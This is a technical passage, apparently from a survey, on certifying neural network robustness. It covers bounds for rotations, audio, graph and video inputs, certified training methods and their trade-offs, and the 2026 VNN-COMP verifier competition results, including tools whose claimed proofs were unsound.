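The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of axes, so more axes require smaller angles. Lorenz and colleagues also extended DeepG to point clouds. The extended version certified slightly more objects in a few cases, but it took 65 seconds for a combination of three transformations, compared with 0.065 seconds.

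The network, PointNet, combines its points with one very large max-pooling layer, for which the usual constant upper bound is loose. 3DCertify takes the maximum in groups of up to ten neurons and derives a sloped upper bound for each group from its convex hull. For x₁ in [−1, 0.25] and x₂ in [0, 1], for example, the maximum is at most 0.25 + 0.75x₂, while the constant bound is 1. For rotations up to 3° without splitting, this raised the certified share from 51.1% to 66.7% with 256 points, but only from 28.1% to 37.1% with 1,024 points. The tests left out PointNet's T-Nets, which improve its accuracy, because linear relaxations could not bound them efficiently.

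Camera motion is harder to verify than either kind of rotation. If a camera moves sideways by a distance t, a point at depth Z shifts in the image by an amount proportional to t/Z, so the verifier needs a model of the scene as well as the photograph. At the edge of a near object, the background can suddenly appear or disappear, so a pixel's value may jump, leaving its slope unbounded. MetaRoom, another benchmark in the competition, tests classifiers of indoor objects under camera motion. Its properties allow only movements far smaller than visible camera shake.

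### Sets from a generative model

There is no known formula for how a photograph changes when a face starts to smile, so a generative network G, which turns a short code vector into an image, can supply the perturbation set. The verifier places G before the classifier and lets the code vary, for instance along a straight line between two codes. If G is piecewise linear, it maps this line to a chain of straight segments in image space.

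*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) uses such chains in a tool called GCERT. For rotations and translations, the distance between a pixel's upper and lower bounds was around 40% smaller than with DeepG. However, DeepG's lines provably enclose every rotated image, while GCERT's chain contains the images that G produces. If G draws a rotated digit slightly wrong, the certificate may not cover the correctly rotated digit.

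### Sound

Many speech classifiers take as input a spectrum computed from the recording. Verifying a classifier over a box around the spectrum would be easy, but the box would not correspond to a known amount of noise in the recording. Ryou and colleagues therefore developed custom bounds for the preprocessing that computes the spectrum, so that certificates from their verifier, PROVER, apply to the recording.

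1. Cut the recording into short overlapping frames and fade out their ends. This is linear.
2. Apply the Fourier transform, which gives two numbers, r and s, for each frequency. This is also linear.
3. Compute the power r² + s². Each square gets a chord above and a tangent below.
4. Add up the power within bands of neighbouring frequencies, which is linear.
5. Take the logarithm, which gets a tangent above and a chord below.

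The choice of tangent in step 3 affects step 5. Suppose r ranges over [0.1, 0.5] and s is 0. The tangent at the midpoint is 0.6r − 0.09, which falls to −0.03 at r = 0.1. The logarithm then has no finite lower bound, even though the true power is at least 0.01. The tangent at r = 0.1 gives a lower bound on the power of exactly 0.01. If a whole band might be silent, the logarithm's bound is finite only if the program adds a small constant before taking the logarithm, whichever tangent is used.

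### Graphs

In a graph network, each node has a vector of features. A message-passing layer adds the vectors of a node's neighbours, multiplies the sum by a weight matrix and applies an activation. If only the features can change, the sum is linear in them and the usual bounding methods apply directly.

*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) verifies networks of this kind with star sets. A star set resembles a zonotope, but its error terms can satisfy any linear constraints instead of each ranging from −1 to 1. NNV3 keeps the graph's connections fixed while the features of nodes and edges vary. Tumlin and colleagues tested three graph architectures that predict voltages in a standard 24-node test grid. They varied the power values at the nodes by 0.00001 to 0.01 and checked whether each node's predicted voltage stayed within safe limits. They used ten grid states per architecture and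 present the results as a demonstration that the method works, not as a test of how far it scales. The proofs concern the network's predictions, which could differ from the real voltages.

Adding or removing edges changes the sum itself. Give each possible edge into a node a variable eⱼ that is 1 if the edge exists and 0 if not, so that the sum becomes

e₁h₁ + e₂h₂ + … ,

where hⱼ is the value at node j. In the first layer the values hⱼ are fixed, so each added or removed edge changes the sum by a known amount. If at most k edges can change, the exact maximum is the original sum plus the k largest positive gains, as with changed pixels. For example, take a node whose neighbours have the values 3 and 1, while the two unconnected nodes have the values 2 and −4. The original sum is 4. One edge change can raise it to 6 or lower it to 0. If every edge could change freely, the range would be [−4,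 6].

In later layers, hⱼ depends on the edges too, so each term is a product of two variables. If h lies in [l, u] and e may take any value from 0 to 1, the McCormick planes are

eh ≤ ue and eh ≤ h − l(1 − e)

eh ≥ le and eh ≥ h − u(1 − e).

The backward pass collects each edge's coefficients from all layers before it picks the k largest gains. Otherwise, the bound would allow an attacker to remove an edge in one layer and keep it in the next. Allowing fractional values of e does not loosen the bound at this final step, because a linear function reaches its maximum where at most k edges change completely and the rest do not change. Many graph networks also divide by the number of neighbours, which changes with the edges and therefore needs its own relaxation.

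### Video and perturbed weights

Video needs no new relaxation in principle, since convolution over time is linear, just like convolution over an image. The difficulty is size, because more frames or larger images require more memory and time. NNV3 was tested on a classifier of four-frame videos of handwritten digits, in which every pixel could change by up to 3/255. It proved robustness for seven of ten videos, in about 37 seconds on average, and returned "unknown" for the other three. The counts were the same for smaller perturbations.

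NNV3 can also keep the input fixed and let the weights vary, for example to cover rounding errors from storing them at lower precision. If v is the fixed input to a fully connected layer and each of the layer's weights can change by up to δ, each neuron's weighted sum can change by up to δ‖v‖₁. Every neuron has its own weights, so these changes are independent and the set of possible weighted sums is exactly a box. The later layers can then be verified as usual.

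Tumlin and colleagues tested an MNIST network with five hidden layers on 100 images. They let the weights of one layer change by 0.2% of their range, which corresponds to rounding them to 8 bits. NNV3 verified 69 images, and an earlier method based on interval bounds verified 13. Since a box already describes the perturbed layer exactly, the improvement presumably comes from tighter bounds in the layers after it. Perturbing wide layers, or several layers at once, makes the calculation much slower. The certificates cover the rounded weights but not the rounded arithmetic that a compressed network uses.

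## Training networks that are easy to certify

Many of the best results in the earlier sections came from networks built with certified training, which penalises loose or failing bounds. It raised the share of inputs certified from zero to 94% for Wong and Kolter's MNIST network, and from 0.1% to 74% for Jia and colleagues' text classifier.

### Why ordinary training leaves the bounds loose

Ordinary training optimizes only a network's outputs on the training examples, so it doesn't discourage large weights whose effects cancel on real inputs. IBP adds up the absolute values of the weights, so these effects don't cancel in its bounds, and the intervals widen at every layer.

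The running example shows this when x₂ has a weight w between 0 and 1, so that z₁ = x₁ + wx₂ and z₂ = x₁ − wx₂. The true maximum of y is 2 for every w, but IBP's upper bound is 2 + 2w. Training that penalises the bound therefore pushes w towards 0, where the bound is exact. But at w = 0 the network computes 2·ReLU(x₁) and ignores x₂. At the input (0, 1) it returns 0, whereas the original network returned 1. If x₂ carried useful information, the network has become less accurate as well as easier to certify.

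### The loss at the worst bounded output

Adversarial training runs an attack on each training example and minimises the loss at the worst input it finds. The attack may miss a worse input, so this loss is only a lower bound on the true worst case. Certified training minimises an upper bound instead. Gowal and colleagues give the correct class t its lowest possible score and every other class its highest, according to IBP. If z holds the ordinary scores and ẑ(ε) these worst-case ones, the loss is

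L = κ·ℓ(z, t) + (1 − κ)·ℓ(ẑ(ε), t),

where ℓ is the cross-entropy,

ℓ(z, t) = ln(1 + the sum of exp(zₖ − zₜ) over all k ≠ t).

The cross-entropy rises whenever a wrong class's score increases relative to the correct one's, so the second term is at least as large as the loss at any input in the perturbation set. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one leads by 3 on the original image, but IBP guarantees only a margin of −1. The ordinary loss is 0.05 and the worst-case loss is 1.31, so with κ = 1/2 almost all of the change in the weights comes from the worst-case term.

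Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) report in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* that pure IBP training frequently diverges because the bounds are so loose at the start. To keep the early bounds from being too loose, Gowal and colleagues start with ε = 0, where the two terms are equal, and raise ε slowly. They also lower κ from 1 to 1/2. Raising ε past the value used for testing made their networks more robust.

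With these schedules, IBP training raised the best certified accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3 from 80.7% to 92.0%, and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 21.8% to 32.0%. Xu and colleagues note that others found the CIFAR-10 result hard to reproduce. Methods with tighter bounds had set the earlier records, but IBP was fast enough to train much larger networks.

A network trained with IBP adapts to IBP in particular. Zhang and colleagues trained a small MNIST network this way. At ε = 0.3, IBP certified 89% of the test images, CROWN 35%, and the method of Wong and Kolter 2%. On ordinary networks, IBP usually certifies the fewest images of the three. It can certify more here because linear bounds are not always tighter than intervals, as the lower bounds on y in the running example showed.

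### CROWN-IBP and loss fusion

CROWN-IBP, the method of Zhang and colleagues, computes the hidden neurons' ranges with IBP and then runs a single CROWN pass back from the output. Its training loss uses a mixture of two lower bounds on each margin,

(1 − β)·m_IBP + β·m_CROWN-IBP,

which is itself a valid lower bound. Training starts with β = 1, when the tighter bound prevents instability, and usually ends with β = 0, which is plain IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP raised certified accuracy from IBP's 44.1% to 54.0%.

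The backward pass has to carry coefficients for every class, so its computation grows with the number of classes. Loss fusion, introduced by Xu and colleagues, avoids this by adding the loss to the computation graph. The cross-entropy is the logarithm of

S = 1 + the sum of exp(−mₖ) over all wrong classes k,

where mₖ is the margin over class k. Since S is one number, a single backward pass can bound it, however many classes there are.

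The fused bound can also be tighter. Suppose two wrong classes have margins 1 + x and 1 − x, where x lies in [−1, 1]. Each margin can fall to 0, so bounding them separately gives S ≤ 3, even though they can't both be 0 at once. If we instead replace each exponential with its chord, x cancels and S ≤ 2.14, which is exact.

On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the version without loss fusion ran out of memory on all four networks that Xu and colleagues tried. With loss fusion, training took about three to five times as long as ordinary training. They also trained a network on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, with images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. It had 16.2% standard accuracy and 8.7% certified accuracy at ε = 1/255.

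### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, found that training with tighter relaxations reduced accuracy more than training with looser ones, although tighter bounds should constrain a network less. They trained the same networks with five relaxations and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. They measured tightness on an ordinarily trained network, as the area under the curve of certified share against radius. The last two columns give certified accuracy on convolutional networks, at ε = 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

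| Relaxation | Tightness | Bound can jump | Highly sensitive | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | no | no | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | yes | no | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP, β = 1 throughout | 2.15 | yes | yes | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | no | yes | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | yes | yes | 70.2% | out of memory |

The row for hBox is the most puzzling. This method treats affine layers as DeepZ does and unstable ReLUs as IBP does, and its bounds are provably tighter than IBP's on every network. The best network for hBox must therefore have at least as high a certified accuracy as the best one for IBP, but gradient descent doesn't find it.

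Jovanović and colleagues propose two reasons. One is that some bounds jump when the weights change slightly. An example is the network ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x in [−1, 1] and one weight w. Its true minimum is 1 for w between −1 and 1, and IBP computes it exactly. CROWN gives the lower line slope 0 if w ≤ 0 and slope 1 if w > 0, so its lower bound is 1 up to w = 0, then drops to 0 and rises back to 1 at w = 1. Gradient ascent on the bound from w = 0.1 moves w up to 1, although moving it down to 0 would raise the bound just as much, because the gradient doesn't reflect the jump.

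The other reason is the bounds' sensitivity to weight changes. DeepZ's lower bound for this network is (1 + w²)/2, which is continuous but already quadratic. With more layers, the bound becomes a ratio of polynomials in the weight change, whose degree can grow exponentially with depth. For two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the degree can be as high as 60,000. Such functions can have many local optima where training gets stuck. IBP's bounds, by contrast, are piecewise linear in any change to the first layer's weights.

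The table shows only a correlation, but Jovanović and colleagues also deliberately made IBP worse. Widening every interval by 1 at each end before each ReLU lowered certified accuracy on MNIST to 80.0%. Another version varied the widening between 0 and 1, with 1,000 jumps per unit. Its bounds were tighter than with the constant widening, but certified accuracy fell to 57.0%. With one jump per unit, certified accuracy was 81.8%, so a few discontinuities do little harm.

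The tighter relaxations were difficult to repair. For example, holding CROWN's lower slope at 1 removes the jump where the slope switches but creates another where the neuron becomes inactive. None of the modified relaxations produced better networks than IBP when used in training.

### Smoothing the loss

Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, change the loss instead of the relaxation. They replace the loss at the current weights with its average over weights perturbed by Gaussian noise. In the one-weight example, this turns the jump into a steep slope that gradient descent can follow. They prove that the smoothed loss is infinitely differentiable. The noise must be large enough to remove the bad local optima but not so large that it flattens the whole loss.

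Nobody can compute this average exactly for a real network. One approximation, PGPE, evaluates the loss on 256 perturbed copies of the network and needs no gradients. The table compares it with ordinary gradient descent on a small convolutional network. All figures are certified accuracies from the same complete verifier.

| Dataset, ε | IBP, gradient | IBP, PGPE | DeepPoly, gradient | DeepPoly, PGPE |
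|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.2% | 87.0% | 90.0% | 91.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.2% | 74.0% | 66.7% | 74.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.7% | 34.1% | 36.7% | 39.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.7% | 21.8% | 23.0% | 22.2% |

With PGPE, the tighter relaxation beats IBP in every row, as the explanation predicts. But at the larger radii, IBP with ordinary gradients is still the best of the four.

A second approximation, RGS, averages the gradients at two perturbed points and is up to 40 times faster. It is also harder to justify, because every sampled gradient in the one-weight example is 0 or 1, so their average doesn't reflect the jump. RGS still worked well at small radii. On a CIFAR-10 network with 1.25 million parameters, DeepPoly with RGS reached 59.3% certified accuracy at radius 2/255, compared with 56.4% for the best competing method.

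On a smaller network in the same experiments, DeepPoly with ordinary gradients already beat IBP by 53.2% to 45.4%, and RGS added less than two points. The paradox therefore does not occur in every setting and seems to be mainly a problem at large radii. Balauca and colleagues could not train the larger network that the leading methods use, because computing DeepPoly's bounds for it takes too long.

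### Training on bounds that are not sound

A bound used only for training doesn't have to be sound, because a separate verifier can check the finished network. The leading methods use this freedom to combine IBP with attacks.

SABR first runs an attack, then applies IBP to a small box around the input the attack found. The box has radius τε, with τ below 1, and lies inside the perturbation set. In the running example, the attack finds a point with x₁ = 1. With τ = 0.1, the small box could have x₁ in [0.8, 1] and x₂ in [−0.1, 0.1]. IBP then gives y ≤ 2.2, much closer to the true maximum of 2 than the bound of 4 it gives for the full set. But the tighter bound doesn't cover inputs outside the small box, where a weak attack may have missed a worse input.

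TAPS divides the network in two. IBP computes a box of possible values for a hidden layer, and an attack then searches that box for the values that cause the highest loss. IBP overestimates the range of hidden values and the attack underestimates the highest loss within it, so the errors partly cancel. STAPS combines TAPS with SABR's small input boxes.

MTL-IBP is simpler. It computes IBP's loss and the loss under attack separately, and minimises

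α·L_IBP + (1 − α)·L_attack.

With α = 1 this is IBP training, and with α = 0 it is adversarial training.

These networks, such as those trained with SABR, keep more of their accuracy but need a stronger verifier. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retrained networks with published settings for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. CROWN certified 53% of images for the IBP-trained network, and an attack failed on 58%, which left about 5% undecided. For the SABR-trained network, CROWN certified 46% and the attack failed on 64%, which left about 18% undecided. The original SABR network had reached 63% with a complete verifier.

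### Current accuracy, and the checks that time out

Ladner and colleagues describe a 2026 benchmark built from six networks trained with MTL-IBP. α,β-CROWN checked each network on all 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Dataset, ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
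| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out, using more than 800 hours of computing time without producing an answer. The timeouts also make it unclear which network is more robust. At 2/255, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but if every timed-out image were robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the narrower one 72.6%.

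Networks trained for certification at radius 8/255 misclassify more than 40% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images, while ordinary networks misclassify well under 10%. Certified accuracy at that radius has risen by only about 3.5 percentage points since the first IBP results in 2018.

### How to compare training methods

Every method can be tuned to trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy, so comparing one configuration of each can mislead. Kaulen and colleagues propose comparing Pareto fronts instead. A configuration is on a method's front if no other configuration of that method does at least as well on both measures and better on one. To find the fronts, they ran an automated search with 300 training runs per method and setting, using fast incomplete verifiers during the search and α,β-CROWN only for the final candidates.

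The table compares some of their results with those from CTBench, an earlier benchmark that tuned the same methods by grid search. Each cell gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent, with CTBench's figures before the arrow.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5, 56.0 → 69.2, 56.0 | 48.5, 35.3 → 51.0, 35.4 | 26.8, 19.8 → 32.1, 21.6 |
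| CROWN-IBP | 67.6, 57.1 → 76.3, 60.9 | 48.3, 32.6 → 52.5, 34.4 | 28.4, 22.1 → 30.8, 22.2 |
| SABR | 77.9, 63.6 → 80.2, 64.4 | 52.7, 35.3 → 56.1, 34.3 | 30.6, 21.0 → 42.1, 27.4 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8, 64.4 → 79.9, 64.5 | 54.3, 35.4 → 54.2, 35.3 | 36.0, 27.7 → 39.8, 30.7 |

Better tuning alone raised CROWN-IBP's standard accuracy by almost nine points at 2/255. At the two smaller radii, SABR and MTL-IBP are clearly ahead, with SABR better on standard accuracy and MTL-IBP on certified accuracy. At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined front and differ little. The search also selected more of CROWN's bound in the CROWN-IBP mixture at 2/255 and almost none at 8/255, which fits the paradox.

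All these figures are probably too high, because researchers in this field commonly tune on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on a separate fifth of the training images, the fronts were worse in almost every comparison. If the networks then trained on only the other four fifths, the smaller training set explains part of the drop. They also found that a verification limit of 100 seconds gave the same fronts on CIFAR-10 as 1,000 seconds. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the shorter limit cut the total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours.

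The random seed used in training is another source of error. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in their seed. The standard deviation of their standard accuracies was only 0.057 points, but at ε = 0.007 the share of images certified averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. On photographs of Mars that may show frost, the largest standard deviation of this share was 11.8 points. Le and Cao compare these figures with 11 papers on certified robustness, whose largest improvements were between 2 and 10 points. None of those papers reported confidence intervals.

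That comparison is not quite fair, because Le and Cao trained their networks in the ordinary way, which does nothing to control the bounds. The choice of radius also exaggerates the spread. The average share certified fell from 81.6% at ε = 0.006 to 22.3% at ε = 0.008, so a small difference in typical radius between two networks becomes a large difference in the share certified. For networks with certified training, Kaulen and colleagues found a standard deviation of at most 0.5 points over three seeds. Differences of a few points between certified training methods can therefore be real, but the differences of a few tenths in the table above mean little.

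### Transformers and other architectures

More elaborate image classifiers have brought little benefit. Xu and colleagues trained DenseNet, WideResNet and ResNeXt with loss fusion on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. These networks reached certified accuracies between 31.8% and 32.4%, slightly below the 33.4% of a plain seven-layer convolutional network.

Certified training has carried over better to text. Xu and colleagues trained film-review classifiers using IBP to bound the hidden values and a backward pass to bound the loss, allowing up to six words to be replaced with synonyms.

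| Network | Standard accuracy, ordinary training | Standard accuracy, certified training | Certified for six changed words, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 84.9% | 79.4% | 0.6% → 76.6% |
| Transformer | 82.0% | 78.5% | 38.7% → 77.4% |

The transformer lost only 3.5 points of standard accuracy, and its certified share doubled. Plain IBP training did almost as well, with 76.6% certified. But the task has only two classes and a short list of synonyms for each word. A network can therefore become robust by treating synonyms alike, which is much easier than tolerating any small change to every pixel.

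Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026), in *Veriphi*, tested a small network that applies the same layers repeatedly. They report that IBP training helped on MNIST but failed on CIFAR-10, where the adversarially trained network had far more certified images. The evidence is weak because they trained the two CIFAR-10 networks at different radii. On MNIST, the certified share for the IBP-trained network also rises from 18% at ε = 0.01 to 78% at ε = 0.08. The true share can't rise with the radius, because a certificate for a larger radius also covers any smaller one.

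The competition's vision transformer benchmark suggests that IBP training currently contributes little for this architecture. The benchmark contains two CIFAR-10 networks, one with two layers and one with three, which use batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation. Both were trained mainly against attacks, and only one used an IBP loss, with a weight of 0.01. That network's standard accuracy is 62.2%, compared with 59.8% for the other. The networks also differ in depth and patch size, and there is no ordinarily trained version of either, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the IBP loss on accuracy.

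## What current verifiers prove, and how reliable the proofs are

Papers on verification usually use different networks, hardware and time limits, so their results are hard to compare. The annual competition, VNN-COMP, runs all tools on the same problems and on machines that cost the same to rent. Its results are the best available evidence of what verifiers can do, but not all of the tools' answers are proofs.

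### How the 2026 competition worked

Eleven teams entered 13 tools. Each tool ran on a rented cloud machine with either a graphics processor (GPU) or 64 virtual processor cores and no GPU. Ten of the 13 used a GPU.

Each case consists of a network, a property and a time limit, which the benchmark's proposer sets. The regular track contained the 24 benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for, with 3,373 cases in total. The average time limit per benchmark ranged from 20 seconds for the sentence classifiers of safeNLP to 20 minutes for VGG16, a large image classifier. Another six benchmarks formed an extended track.

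The organisers scale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100. A benchmark with 12 cases therefore counts as much as one with 1,080. α,β-CROWN, which combines tuned linear bounds with branch and bound, won the regular track with 2,344 of 2,400 possible points. It solved 3,164 cases, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. More than a third of the solved cases came from safeNLP, whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters, so the totals are weak evidence of how it performs on large networks.

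### Results by architecture

The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on half of the benchmarks, as Ladner and colleagues report them. "Inputs" is the number of input values that can vary, and "open" counts the cases the tool neither proved nor refuted. A dash means the network's size is unclear.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Cases | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
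| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Drone controller with Lyapunov function | 275 | 6 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Power-grid planning, with sines and squares | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 69 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Database and video-streaming networks | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 194 | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
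| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet ResNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small YOLO object detector | – | 8,112 | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Binarised traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

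(ResNets are convolutional networks with skip connections. For YOLO, the property is that at least one of the detector's boxes still identifies the object.)

### Why parameter counts mislead

α,β-CROWN proved every property tested on a network with 138 million parameters but left 77 cases unresolved for transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. Attention is harder to bound than convolution, but the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

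The VGG16 properties allow changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. If only a few values can vary, most neurons stay stable and need no relaxation. Another benchmark feeds the output of an image generator into a second network that scores the image. These networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the 21 cases.

The transformer benchmark also leaves out the easy cases. The α,β-CROWN team, which created it, removed images that an attack with 1,000 restarts could break and images that a simple CROWN-like method could certify. For the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet ResNets, the same team removed cases that plain CROWN could prove but kept some with known counterexamples. The shares in the table are therefore not certified accuracies, and a transformer with 123 proofs out of 200 hard cases might do much better on ordinary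 test images.

How a network was trained also affects the results. The CIFAR-100 ResNets used CROWN's bounds during training, while the fully connected image classifiers include ordinarily trained networks, which helps explain why 127 of those 180 cases have counterexamples. Certified training doesn't make every case easy, though. One benchmark has 60 cases from six networks with certified training, and α,β-CROWN had previously failed to solve 18 of those cases in 1,000 seconds. With an average of six minutes per case, it proved 27 of the 60 and refuted 11.

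Even two networks that compute the same function can differ in difficulty. The ReluSplitter benchmark rewrites networks so that stable neurons become unstable. To see how this can work, take a ReLU whose input z lies in [1, 3], so that it always returns z. The expression

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

also equals z, but both of its ReLUs are unstable. With lower slopes of 1/2, the linear bounds are z − 1/2 and z + 1/2 instead of exactly z. α,β-CROWN still solved all 120 cases in this benchmark, but other tools had more trouble.

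The traffic-sign networks are hard to bound tightly because they are binarised and use the sign function, which jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. If a neuron's input can be negative or positive, its upper and lower linear bounds must be at least 2 apart at zero, however narrow the input range, whereas a ReLU's relaxation tightens as the range narrows. No tool proved any of the traffic-sign properties, but 36 of the 45 are false, so at most nine could be proved.

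### What bounding achieves without splitting

SuperSimple, an intentionally basic entry by Konstantin Kaulen, runs an attack, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits a problem into cases. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, compared with α,β-CROWN's 1,982. A standard attack is therefore enough to refute most false properties, but most true ones need more than one round of bounding.

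The gap between SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN varies a lot by benchmark. On networks that classify malware, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121. On ACAS Xu, SuperSimple proved 54 and α,β-CROWN proved 139. SuperSimple proved nothing on the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet ResNets, but the benchmark's creators had removed every property that CROWN could prove, so only α-CROWN's tuning could have helped SuperSimple there.

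Splitting accounts for only part of the difference. SuperSimple ran without a GPU and has no results on eight of the 24 benchmarks, where α,β-CROWN proved 375 properties. Some of these failures probably came from slow hardware or unsupported operations rather than loose bounds. α,β-CROWN also uses cutting planes and, on small networks, a mixed integer solver.

### A verifier written with a coding agent

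Vibecheck placed second with 2,279 points, 1,947 proofs and 1,161 counterexamples, and received no penalties. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic. PyRAT placed third with 1,814 points.

Vibecheck mostly combines techniques that other verifiers already use, including zonotopes, tuned ReLU slopes, mixed integer programming and branch and bound on a GPU. Its developers were also experts. Bak is one of the competition's organisers and had previously written another verifier, nnenum, which came eleventh. The result suggests that experts no longer need years to build a competitive verifier. α,β-CROWN was still ahead on the hardest benchmarks, with 27 proofs to Vibecheck's 22 on the networks with certified training and 123 to 111 on the transformers.

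### Changes since 2025

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the previous year's competition, which included many of the same benchmarks. Comparing the two years is difficult because the cases differ. For example, one of the 18 VGG16 cases had a counterexample in 2025 and none did in 2026.

NeuralSAT, another GPU-based verifier, offers a rough check because the two competition reports list the same version of it. If the reports are right, changes in its results come from the cases or the test conditions, not from better methods. Each table cell gives the number of proofs, then the number of counterexamples.

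| Benchmark | Cases | α,β-CROWN, 2025 | α,β-CROWN, 2026 | NeuralSAT, 2025 | NeuralSAT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 100, 29 | 127, 33 | 87, 25 | 104, 33 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 137, 38 | 139, 38 | 116, 37 | 100, 36 |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 125, 0 | 123, 0 | 67, 0 | 63, 0 |
| YOLO | 72 | 61, 0 | 66, 0 | 52, 0 | 64, 0 |

On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN solved 31 more cases than the year before and NeuralSAT solved 25 more, so the gains probably reflect easier cases more than better verifiers. The same may be true of YOLO. On TinyImageNet, α,β-CROWN proved two more properties while NeuralSAT proved 16 fewer, which hints at some real improvement in α,β-CROWN. There is no sign of progress on transformers.

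### When "proved" does not mean proved

The organisers usually don't know whether a property holds, so they accept a tool's claim that it does unless another tool submits a valid counterexample. "Proved" in the tables above therefore means that the tool claimed a proof and no other tool refuted it.

Under this rule, a tool can earn points for many unsound answers. SobolBox searches for counterexamples by sampling and local optimisation. If it finds none and the most extreme outputs it has computed satisfy the property, it reports that the property holds. These answers are unsound, according to the tool's own description, but in 2026 it earned points for 204 of them and received only two penalties.

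Mistakes are even harder to detect on the transformer benchmark. ACT, a verifier that came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 cases, while the next-best tool, α,β-CROWN, reported 123. Nobody submitted a counterexample, so ACT received full points. The benchmark's creators warn that their filtering removed most cases with adversarial examples, so the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT's answers also lowered the other tools' scores, and α,β-CROWN received 61.5 points instead of 100.

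Tools can also contradict each other. In the 2025 competition, NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 cases and α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29, so the two tools disagreed on at least 19 cases. Kaulen and colleagues scored the competition under two rules. The first required a counterexample to violate the property with no tolerance when the organisers ran it, and both tools kept their points. The second allowed a counterexample to fall short of a violation by up to 10⁻⁶. Under that rule, NNV received 19 penalties, and its score on the benchmark fell from 100 to 0.

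However, a tolerance creates its own problem, because it changes which inputs count as counterexamples. In the running example, the property y < 2.0000005 is true, since the maximum of y is 2. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the input (1, 0) would still count as a counterexample. One tool could therefore prove the property while another refutes it, and both results would be valid under the rules.

In 2026, the organisers therefore required counterexamples to lie exactly within the allowed input set, and computed the outputs themselves with a fixed version of the software. If the outputs fell short of violating the property by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still received its points, but its counterexample did not count against other tools.

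The number of penalties is only a rough measure of unsoundness because it includes both false proofs and invalid counterexamples. Agate, an early prototype, had 955 incorrect results, which its developer attributes to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 86 incorrect results on safeNLP, where it also found 573 valid counterexamples. The total, 659, is close to the 662 properties that α,β-CROWN found to be false, so most of the 86 penalties were probably for faulty counterexamples to properties that are false. Without them, NeuralSAT would have placed third. A user would prefer this sort of mistake to a false proof, because they can detect it immediately by running the network on the supposed counterexample.

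### Tests with known answers

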